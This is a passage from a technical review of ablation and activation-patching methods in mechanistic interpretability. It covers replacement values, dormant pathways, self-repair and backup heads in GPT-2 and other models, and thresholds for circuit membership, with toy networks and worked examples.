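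They argue that a measure of a component's importance should include only deletion. A constant carries no information about the input, so if an equally uninformative replacement does more damage than that constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they ablated each attention head and MLP layer by several methods. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. If they are right, spoofing typically accounted for about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation.

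Matched inputs came much closer, with a ratio of 88.9%, but they can also cause errors. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found that counterfactual values lowered accuracy more than zeros or means did. This is expected, because a value from an input with a different answer pushes the model towards that answer.

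Spoofing is a problem when estimating how much the model relies on a component, because it inflates the estimate. But it can be needed to find a component. A passes CR1 only because setting it to 1 when x is 0 gives the rest of the network false information, so a method that eliminated all spoofing would never find A by ablating it alone.

Optimal ablation has its own problem, because it fits the constant to the task. If x were 1 nine times out of ten, the best constant output with A and B both ablated would be 0.9. The network would seem almost unharmed on most inputs because 0.9 is close to the most common answer, even though the constant carries no information about the current input. A large loss under optimal ablation is strong evidence that the model depends on information from the component, since no constant could have done better, but a small loss shows only that some constant can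 replace the component's activity with little effect on performance.

### How far scores shift

The replacement value matters even more when researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to measure its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they mean-ablated the rest of the model position by position.

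Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components instead of edges. Ablating edges gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they kept the original token positions. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and calculating the means from more sentences raised them. Miller and colleagues argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with a different method.

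More recent work has found that the replacement value can also determine whether an effect exists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from when the researchers resampled activations in the rest of the model. This advantage was significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028), but it was not significant in any model under mean ablation and disappeared under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from specialised circuits. Zeroing edges also reduced accuracy to below 0.4% in models with at least 410 million parameters, while mean ablation left it between 14% and 68% across the models tested. Because these tests zeroed 71–95% of the edges, the drop is weak evidence about any single edge.

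The choice of replacement value also affects results for single components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, and checked how well the ranking identified the known backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros as the replacement, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means.

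### Is ablation an ideal intervention?

On the network's computational graph, ablation is almost by construction an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense, so these disagreements are unlikely to arise from its failure to be one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the forward pass as a deterministic causal model, with the prompt as its external input and patching as Pearl's do-operation. Overwriting an activation meets Woodward's first three conditions because the program replaces only that value.

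A constant or a random draw also meets the fourth condition, independence from other causes of the output. A value from a matched input may not. The researcher constructed that input from the original prompt, so across many prompts the value may correlate with everything else the prompt affects. Comparing the patched and normal runs of the same prompt solves this by holding the prompt fixed.

The real trouble is that Woodward's conditions put no limit on *which* value an intervention may set. Ahmad and colleagues provide a scale for comparing values. If a component has activation a on a prompt and a′ on the prompt's partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then the dose of a replacement v is

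λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

The normal activation has a dose of 1, the partner's activation has a dose of −1, and their midpoint has a dose of 0. For a neuron with activations 1 and −1, zero ablation has a dose of 0 and removes only the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. For a neuron with activations 12 and 10, it has a dose of 2(0 − 11)/2 = −11, far beyond the partner's dose of −1. A researcher would report both interventions as zero ablation. S has no defined dose, because a − a′ is 0.

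A dose of −11 violates Matching if the neuron never comes near 0 in normal runs.

### Activations that do not occur in normal runs

Interventions often produce activations outside the range the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen even when every number comes from a real run. Suppose a layer's normal activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and two inputs give the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also found that activations produced by three common intervention methods differed more from natural activations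 than natural activations differed from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by weights W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream of that multiplication changes. Others activate parts of the network that are silent in normal runs, as in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. It has three hidden units that read four numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into 0:

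u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive sum means class A. The two class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn a class B state into class A, a researcher might add the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first class B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which gives u₁ = 0, u₂ = 0 and u₃ = 0.5. The network now answers "A", but only because of u₃, which is 0 for all four original states and so never contributes to that answer in normal runs.

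The same network shows how mean ablation can go wrong. Each of the two class A states gives a positive sum, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), makes all three units 0 and so does not give a positive sum. An average of normal activations can therefore be abnormal, like the value 1/2 for A in the four-part network.

Researchers can't avoid unnatural states altogether, since even distinguishing A from C in the four-part network requires combinations of values that never occur in normal runs. They should try to keep each component within its normal range and check whether the new combination activates anything unusual downstream.

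*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared activations in the language model Gemma 3 before and after steering, patching and noising, at the point of intervention. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. This is good evidence that the interventions did not grossly damage the activations. But 95% of pairs of natural activations at those positions had a similarity of at least 0.997, so the measure could easily miss a small but important difference.

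### Dormant pathways

The danger is greater when researchers replace only part of a component's activation and use training to choose the part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x), Y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal reaches Y through h₃. The first number, h₁, follows the input but has no influence on Y, and h₂ could influence Y but is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0. The patch splits the difference in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂, so the activation becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0). The output becomes 2 × 1/2 + 0 = 1, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The patched direction therefore appears to carry the signal, although it combines only a sterile effect (h₁) and a dormant pathway (h₂).

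Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute much to indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. Patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. They then deleted the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. This part can't affect the model, yet without it the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction that DAS found in the residual stream, the same deletion reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

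Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network one could rotate the axes so that the combined direction becomes the genuine carrier. They think this reply is less plausible in GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues rejected the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024.

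Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a comparison that doesn't depend on settling this. They prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the toy network, patching the combined direction changes the output by 1, patching h₃ by 1, and patching the remaining direction, h₁ minus h₂, by −1. These sum to 1, the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

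They trace most of the excess to the training objective. Just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction trained with the usual DAS objective changed the model's answer three times as much as patching the whole state did. Training directions to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Patching the entire component for comparison requires no training and only one more run per pair of inputs.

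Checking how close an activation is to natural ones is less useful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation identified those interventions with scores of only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Interventions that worked by the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations.

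Liu and Chen's test restricts later neurons to the ranges they have in natural runs and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neurons was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% on one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but that was for a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the genuine direction. Ordinary patching seems fairly safe from hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range, but pathways that only produce unnatural combinations remain hard to rule out.

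### Components that carry several features

An intervention can be ideal for a component and still be fat-handed towards the features that component carries. Suppose a head's output is h = (f, g), where f encodes the repeated name and g encodes the sentence's language, and only g affects the measured output. Zeroing the head removes both features and changes the measured output, so a researcher who thinks of this component as "the name head" may conclude that the name matters. A better experiment can separate f from g, unlike in the original fat-handedness problem, where nobody could change a whole without changing its parts.

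Patching from a matched input, here a sentence in the same language with a different repeated name, changes the name feature f and leaves the language feature g alone. This is the best argument for counterfactual values, and it applies even if the researcher doesn't know where in the activation each feature lies. The method depends on how well the pair of inputs isolates the feature, and many behaviours have no natural pair.

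Deleting a direction instead of the whole output also narrows the intervention. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model counts the characters in a line, deleted the directions that represent the count and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. It warns that in general such directions may also carry other features, but considers this less likely here because the count is active so much of the time. In a finer experiment, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count, 42, and added the average for another count. This changes the count while leaving most of the activation in place.

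### Which value to use

| Question | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the component carry what distinguishes these two inputs? | its value on a matched input | the new value pushes towards the other answer |
| Does the behaviour depend on how the component varies over the task? | its mean, or values from random inputs | the mean may never occur; random values may mislead |
| Does the model need any information about the input from this component? | the optimal constant | the constant may supply a common answer |
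| Does the behaviour need the component's constant output? | zero, and at least one other unusual value | general damage to the model |

Matched inputs are the best starting point for deciding whether a head belongs to a circuit, because they keep the head within its normal range and change the fewest features. If no good pairs exist, mean ablation is a reasonable substitute, with some resampled runs to check that the result doesn't depend on an average activation that the head never produces.

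Zero ablation is most useful after these tests, for finding standing conditions. If zeroing a head destroys the behaviour but mean ablation leaves it intact, either the behaviour needs the head's constant output or the zero value itself disrupted the model. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that for granted. But zeroing a head that every task needs will also prevent the model from producing names. A researcher should therefore zero the same head on unrelated tasks before listing it as a standing condition for this one.

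## Testing components that have backups

In the four-part network, ablating A or B alone leaves the output at 1 when x is 1, but ablating both stops the behaviour. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would therefore miss both. Language models also contain components that back each other up, and the best way to test them depends on whether both work at the same time or one works only after the other fails.

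### Working together or standing by

A and B work at the same time. A silent backup does nothing until another component fails. To build one, we can leave out C and S, make B depend on A, and add an idle component D for comparison:

A = x, B = x × (1 − A), D = 0

Y = max(A, B, D)

When x is 1, A is 1, so B is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the output is 1. If we set A to 0, B becomes 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and the output stays at 1. Setting both to 0 makes the output 0.

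In the intact network, B and D are indistinguishable. Both are 0 on every input, zeroing either has no effect, and setting either to 1 when x is 0 turns the output on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that any score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone can give a perfectly silent backup the same value as an irrelevant component.

Philosophers call the first arrangement overdetermination and the second preemption. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), overdetermination is commonly said to occur when two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. If Suzy's rock instead arrives first and Billy's would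 have broken the bottle a moment later, her throw preempts his.

Both cases are hard for theories that require a cause to make a difference to its effect. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so its breaking does not depend on her throw. Woodward's definition works better because it lets us hold B at 0 while changing A. But a researcher who ablates one component at a time in an otherwise intact model is in effect applying Lewis's test.

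### Chains of dependence

Lewis knew that his test missed some causes, so he extended it so that C also causes E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. The extended test wrongly counts some things as causes, as another of Hall's examples shows. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The test therefore counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival, but the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would have lived without it.

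Self-repair has the same structure. Ablating A switches B on, and B then keeps the output at 1. Both causal links are real, but the output does not depend on the ablation, because it would also have been 1 without it.

Mueller expects such failures of transitivity to be common in neural networks. He cites a guarantee that transitivity holds if the first component can set the middle one to any of its possible values and every path from the first to the last runs through the middle one. Single heads and neurons will rarely meet both conditions. So the first head in a circuit may not affect the answer, even if there is an arrow from it to a second head and another from the second head to the logits.

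The opposite mistake is to discard every component that has little effect on the output. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next number, but the circuit included none of that feature's inputs. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found earlier features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. He recommends keeping some such components, but not all, because a circuit with every local dependence would be too large to understand.

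### Self-repair in early studies

The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small were the first known example of self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the repair to weaker suppression by the two Negative Name Mover Heads.

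McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer in turn by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct contribution to the favoured token's logit with the total effect of ablating the layer. The total effect was usually smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

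"The Hydra Effect" reports examples in which a later attention layer increased its contribution after an earlier layer's contribution was removed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the favoured token's logit, also reduced it less. For removals in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost contribution. Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation of self-repair that Wang and colleagues suspected, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

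Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They defined

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair when ablated, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

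Part of the repair involved no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less. If n and n′ are the sizes before and after ablation, and only the normalisation responds, then

change in logit = (n/n′ − 1) × logit + (n/n′) × (change in direct effect).

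If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and n/n′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so normalisation offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure only as a rough indication. The effect also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, n/n′ was above 1 in 91% of cases when resampled values replaced the head's output, and in all cases when zeros did.

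They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often did much of the repair on a given prompt, but these neurons differed between prompts.

### Results from 2026

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the indirect object task and found that the larger ones compensated less for ablation. When ablation removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that heads which suppress the predicted name normally subtract 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model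 has less suppression to lift. The study used templated sentences for a single task, though it also found the trend in a second family of models, OPT. Larger models therefore do not necessarily hide the effects of ablation better.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true. They identified one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the total effect on the verdict, and varied those neurons' signal along the dose scale λ, where 1 is the normal activation and −1 the activation on the opposite statement. A later component's contribution to the verdict approximately followed a straight line:

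contribution = own + γλ

With own = 1 and γ = −1, the component contributes 0 in a normal run and 1 when λ is 0. Its response to the signal is the same in both cases, even though it appears to switch on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the indirect object task followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

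These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, but Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a share of a different quantity, so the two figures don't directly conflict. More importantly, a component can contribute nothing and still respond to its rival. When x is 1, our silent backup is B = 1 − A, which is also a straight line.

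### What the remedies detect

The table below shows how each test changes the output of the two small networks. The denoising test runs the network on x = 0 and inserts the component's value from x = 1. The other tests run the network on x = 1 and set the component to 0.

| Test | A or B, working together | A, with a silent backup | B, the silent backup | D, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
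| Denoise it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate it, with the others frozen at their normal values | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate it, with its rival already off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating A and B together lowers the output by 1 in both networks, so testing groups also works, but there are too many groups to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 17 million groups of four. The three Name Mover Heads and all eight backups form one of more than 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of eleven. Gradient estimates such as attribution patching reduce the compute each test needs, but Mueller points out that testing every combination is still impossible.

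Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. The researcher ablates the component with the largest effect, leaves it off, retests all the others, and repeats. Finding eleven heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 134 = 1,529 ablations. The search can fail at the first step, because when A and B work together, ablating either one alone has no effect and the search can't choose a first component. Mueller thinks preemption is easier because simple ablation would find the active component, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. In our network, ablating A alone has no effect under preemption either.

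It is unclear how often complete redundancy occurs. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also noted that when one effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has some effect of its own. Self-repair is also usually partial. Ablating one component at a time will therefore often detect a component that has a backup, but underestimate its contribution.

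### Denoising and freezing

Denoising takes no more runs than noising and finds components that work together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes the earlier results by proving that noising cannot recover all of an OR gate and denoising cannot recover all of an AND gate. Either method recovers ADDER gates, in which the inputs' effects add up.

But denoising misses a silent backup because it restores the backup's inactive state. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations into inactive components. In our network, this would detect B but also D.

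Freezing the backup, B, at its normal value of 0 prevents it from responding when a researcher ablates A. The output then falls to 0, and this drop is A's full effect. When A and B work together, freezing B does not help, because its normal value is 1. A researcher can therefore use freezing to tell the two kinds of redundancy apart.

Gupta and colleagues used it to measure how much the responding heads mattered. They ablated enough heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution and recorded the fall in the logit difference. A negative number means the logit difference rose.

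| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with nothing frozen | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, ablation seemed harmless or even helpful until the researchers froze both groups of heads. The largest model still had useful backups, since freezing them increased the fall by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may be counteracting the backups, but did not test this.

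Freezing combines an ablated component with later activations that would never normally accompany it, which can produce the unnatural states described in the previous section. It also hides any part of an ablated head's effect that normally passes through a frozen head. Researchers should therefore freeze only suspected backups, and perhaps the normalisation, rather than everything downstream.

### Turning the rivals off first

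None of these tests finds B itself. To do that, we have to turn A off and then ablate B. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a method for a whole model. Given a set of components P that the researcher has already found, it scores each remaining component u by

(size of u's ablation effect with P off) − (size of u's ablation effect with P on).

For B in our network, this is 1 − 0 = 1, and for D it is 0 − 0 = 0. With the three Name Mover Heads as P, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, and scoring them all takes 2 + 2 × 141 = 284 forward passes per prompt instead of a search through groups. The scores reached 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing sixteen other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, gave an average of only 0.40, so the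 result depends on removing the right heads.

The known labels are not independent evidence, since Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by ablating the Name Mover Heads. The freezing test is more convincing. With the Name Mover Heads off, freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, though that result varied widely. Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 held-out tests on four kinds of head, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also needs a correct starting set, which it cannot find itself. Denoising could provide one, because it finds A in both of our networks.

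Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* uses a similar idea to define actual causation, meaning what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Subject to some restrictions, the outcome need only depend on the cause under some contingency, in which other variables may have values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we may suppose that Billy didn't throw. Similarly, when A and B work together, A makes a difference if we suppose that B is 0.

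*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows us to hold other variables only at their actual values, which corresponds to freezing. If B is a silent backup, its actual value is 0, and holding it there shows that A caused the output. If A and B work together, B's actual value is 1, so only changing both will change the output, and A is at most part of a joint cause. Turning rivals off uses the more permissive contingencies of the original definition. Under both definitions, a silent B did not cause the output in a normal run, because its value of 0 did not help make the output 1.

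### Whether a silent backup belongs to the circuit

Actual causation supports leaving silent backups out. A component that contributed nothing is not part of the explanation of why the intact model answered "Mary". Craver's test likewise covers only changes under the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, and a model in ordinary use never runs with its Name Mover Heads missing. Including backups also makes it hard to know where to stop, since a backup may have its own backup. Some apparent backups may also be artefacts. Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair could be uninteresting results of forcing a model into states it was never trained to handle.

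The test of contributing causation that Baumgartner and Casini recommend gives the opposite result. If we hold A at 0 and switch x from 0 to 1, B changes, which changes the output, so B is a constituent. There are also practical reasons to count backups as constituents. Someone using a circuit without them would wrongly predict that removing the Name Mover Heads destroys the behaviour, and would fail if they tried to remove the behaviour that way. Mueller adds that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so leaving out redundant components could distort our picture of the whole model.

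McGrath and colleagues ask whether the output is due to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the layers that compensate once it is removed. The answer depends on the phenomenon being explained. A perfectly silent backup is outside the circuit for how the intact model responds to its inputs, but it is part of the circuit for the model's ability to keep doing the task when parts fail. D is also silent but doesn't help in either case, so silence alone doesn't make a component a candidate.

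The backups in GPT-2 small are easier to classify because they contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before any ablation. Rushing and Nanda also found that the same heads move names in more general text, and that they begin doing so on the indirect object task if they receive the input that the Name Mover Heads normally read. They suggest that several heads can move the name, and that the earliest usually does so and signals that it is done. On this view, the backups are ordinary name movers that come later and contribute less. They belong in the circuit even if we count only normal runs, provided that their contribution is large enough. A head that contributes only when other heads are off should go in a separate list, along with the names of those heads.

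## How large an effect is enough for membership

Craver's test and its successors give a yes-or-no result. CR1, for example, sets no minimum size for a component's effect. Patching measures an effect size for every component, and in a transformer few of these are exactly 0. If any nonzero effect were enough, the circuit for almost every behaviour would contain most of the model. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off, and the published list of components depends on that choice.

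### Three ways to set a cut-off

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an early search algorithm that some researchers still use. It starts with the full model, G, and works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. If H is the part of the model that remains so far, ACDC removes an edge when

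D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, averaged over prompts. A removed edge carries the value it has on an altered prompt. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes the year a war ended, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

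A simpler method, often used with attribution patching, is to keep the k components with the largest scores. Choosing k also sets a threshold, since keeping the top 100 components is the same as setting a cut-off just below the hundredth score.

The third method learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each component that determines how much of its normal activation gets through. Training minimises

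(distance from the full model's predictions) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

and the researcher then rounds each value to 0 or 1. The penalty λ acts as a price. Keeping a component costs λ, so training keeps it only if removing it would do more damage than that.

None of these methods reliably handles backups. In the four-part network, Y = S × max(A, B), let x = 1 be the normal input and x = 0 the altered one, and measure distance by the change in Y. If ACDC tests A first, the output stays at 1, so it removes A permanently. Removing B would then lower the output to 0, so it keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. A learned mask also keeps at most one of them, because keeping the second would add a penalty of λ without improving the match. Ranking by noising effects misses both. No value of τ or λ solves this, so a researcher must deal with backups before choosing a cut-off.

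Conmy and colleagues evaluated their methods by comparing the circuits they found at many thresholds with published circuits. But people had compiled the published circuits using their own cut-offs, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. A new behaviour has no published circuit to compare with. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how researchers now choose the threshold τ in such cases. It ran ACDC at many thresholds and looked for circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a KL divergence below 0.5 and were roughly the expected size. A person then picked one of the qualifying circuits for each model.

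### Faithfulness at three thresholds

Requirements like these depend on faithfulness, which researchers usually calculate as a ratio. If m is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, N the full model, C the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ the model with every component ablated, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model.

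Suppose six heads each add a fixed amount to the logit difference, and that the logit difference is 0 when all six are ablated:

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The full model's logit difference is 3.0. Head 6 works against the right answer, like the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. A researcher can apply a cut-off to the size of each effect regardless of its sign, or keep only heads that help:

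| Cut-off | Kept by size | Faithfulness | Kept if helpful | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2.9 / 3 = 0.97 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 / 3 = 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2, 6 | 2.1 / 3 = 0.70 | 1, 2 | 3.0 / 3 = 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.0 / 3 = 0.67 | 1 | 2.0 / 3 = 0.67 |

The circuit with only heads 1 and 2 has perfect faithfulness, although it leaves out four heads that affect the output. Head 6 subtracts 0.9 and heads 3, 4 and 5 together add 0.9, so leaving out all four doesn't change the total. A researcher who lowered the cut-off until faithfulness reached 1 would stop at this circuit and miss head 6, which has almost as large an effect as head 2.

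### Scoring circuits of many sizes

The MIB benchmark avoids depending on one threshold by having each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness, f, against the proportion of edges kept, k, and calculate two areas:

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the score in the earlier comparison of patching methods, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims, finding the components that help with a task and finding all the components that affect it.

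The six heads show how the scores differ. Suppose one method adds heads in order of size, which gives 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, and another adds the most helpful first, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Treating each head as a sixth of the model and joining the points with straight lines, we get:

| Order | Faithfulness with 1 to 6 heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 0.67, 1.00, 0.70, 0.87, 0.97, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
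| Most helpful first | 0.67, 1.00, 1.17, 1.27, 1.30, 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

CPR gives a better score to the method that adds the negative head last, because the circuit outperforms the model while that head is missing. CMD counts the excess as an error, so it gives a better score to the other method. CMD is the right measure for deciding membership, because a component that reliably lowers the correct answer's logit is part of how the model arrives at its output.

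Search algorithms can also miss negative heads. Removing a negative head improves the logit difference, so an algorithm that discards every component it can remove without reducing performance will always discard it. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with the logit difference, it did not recover the negative heads. With the KL divergence, which counts any departure from the model's predictions, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

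MIB's scores depend little on small circuits, because each score is an integral over k, the proportion of the model's edges included in the circuit. Half of the integral's range covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only a hundredth covers circuits with less than 1%. The 68-edge circuit that ACDC found contained 0.2% of the model's edges. A method could fail completely at every size below 1% and add only about 0.01 to its CMD. The scores are useful for choosing a search method, as Mueller and colleagues intended, but someone choosing which circuit to publish should look at the curve itself at small values of k.

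### How stable the effects are

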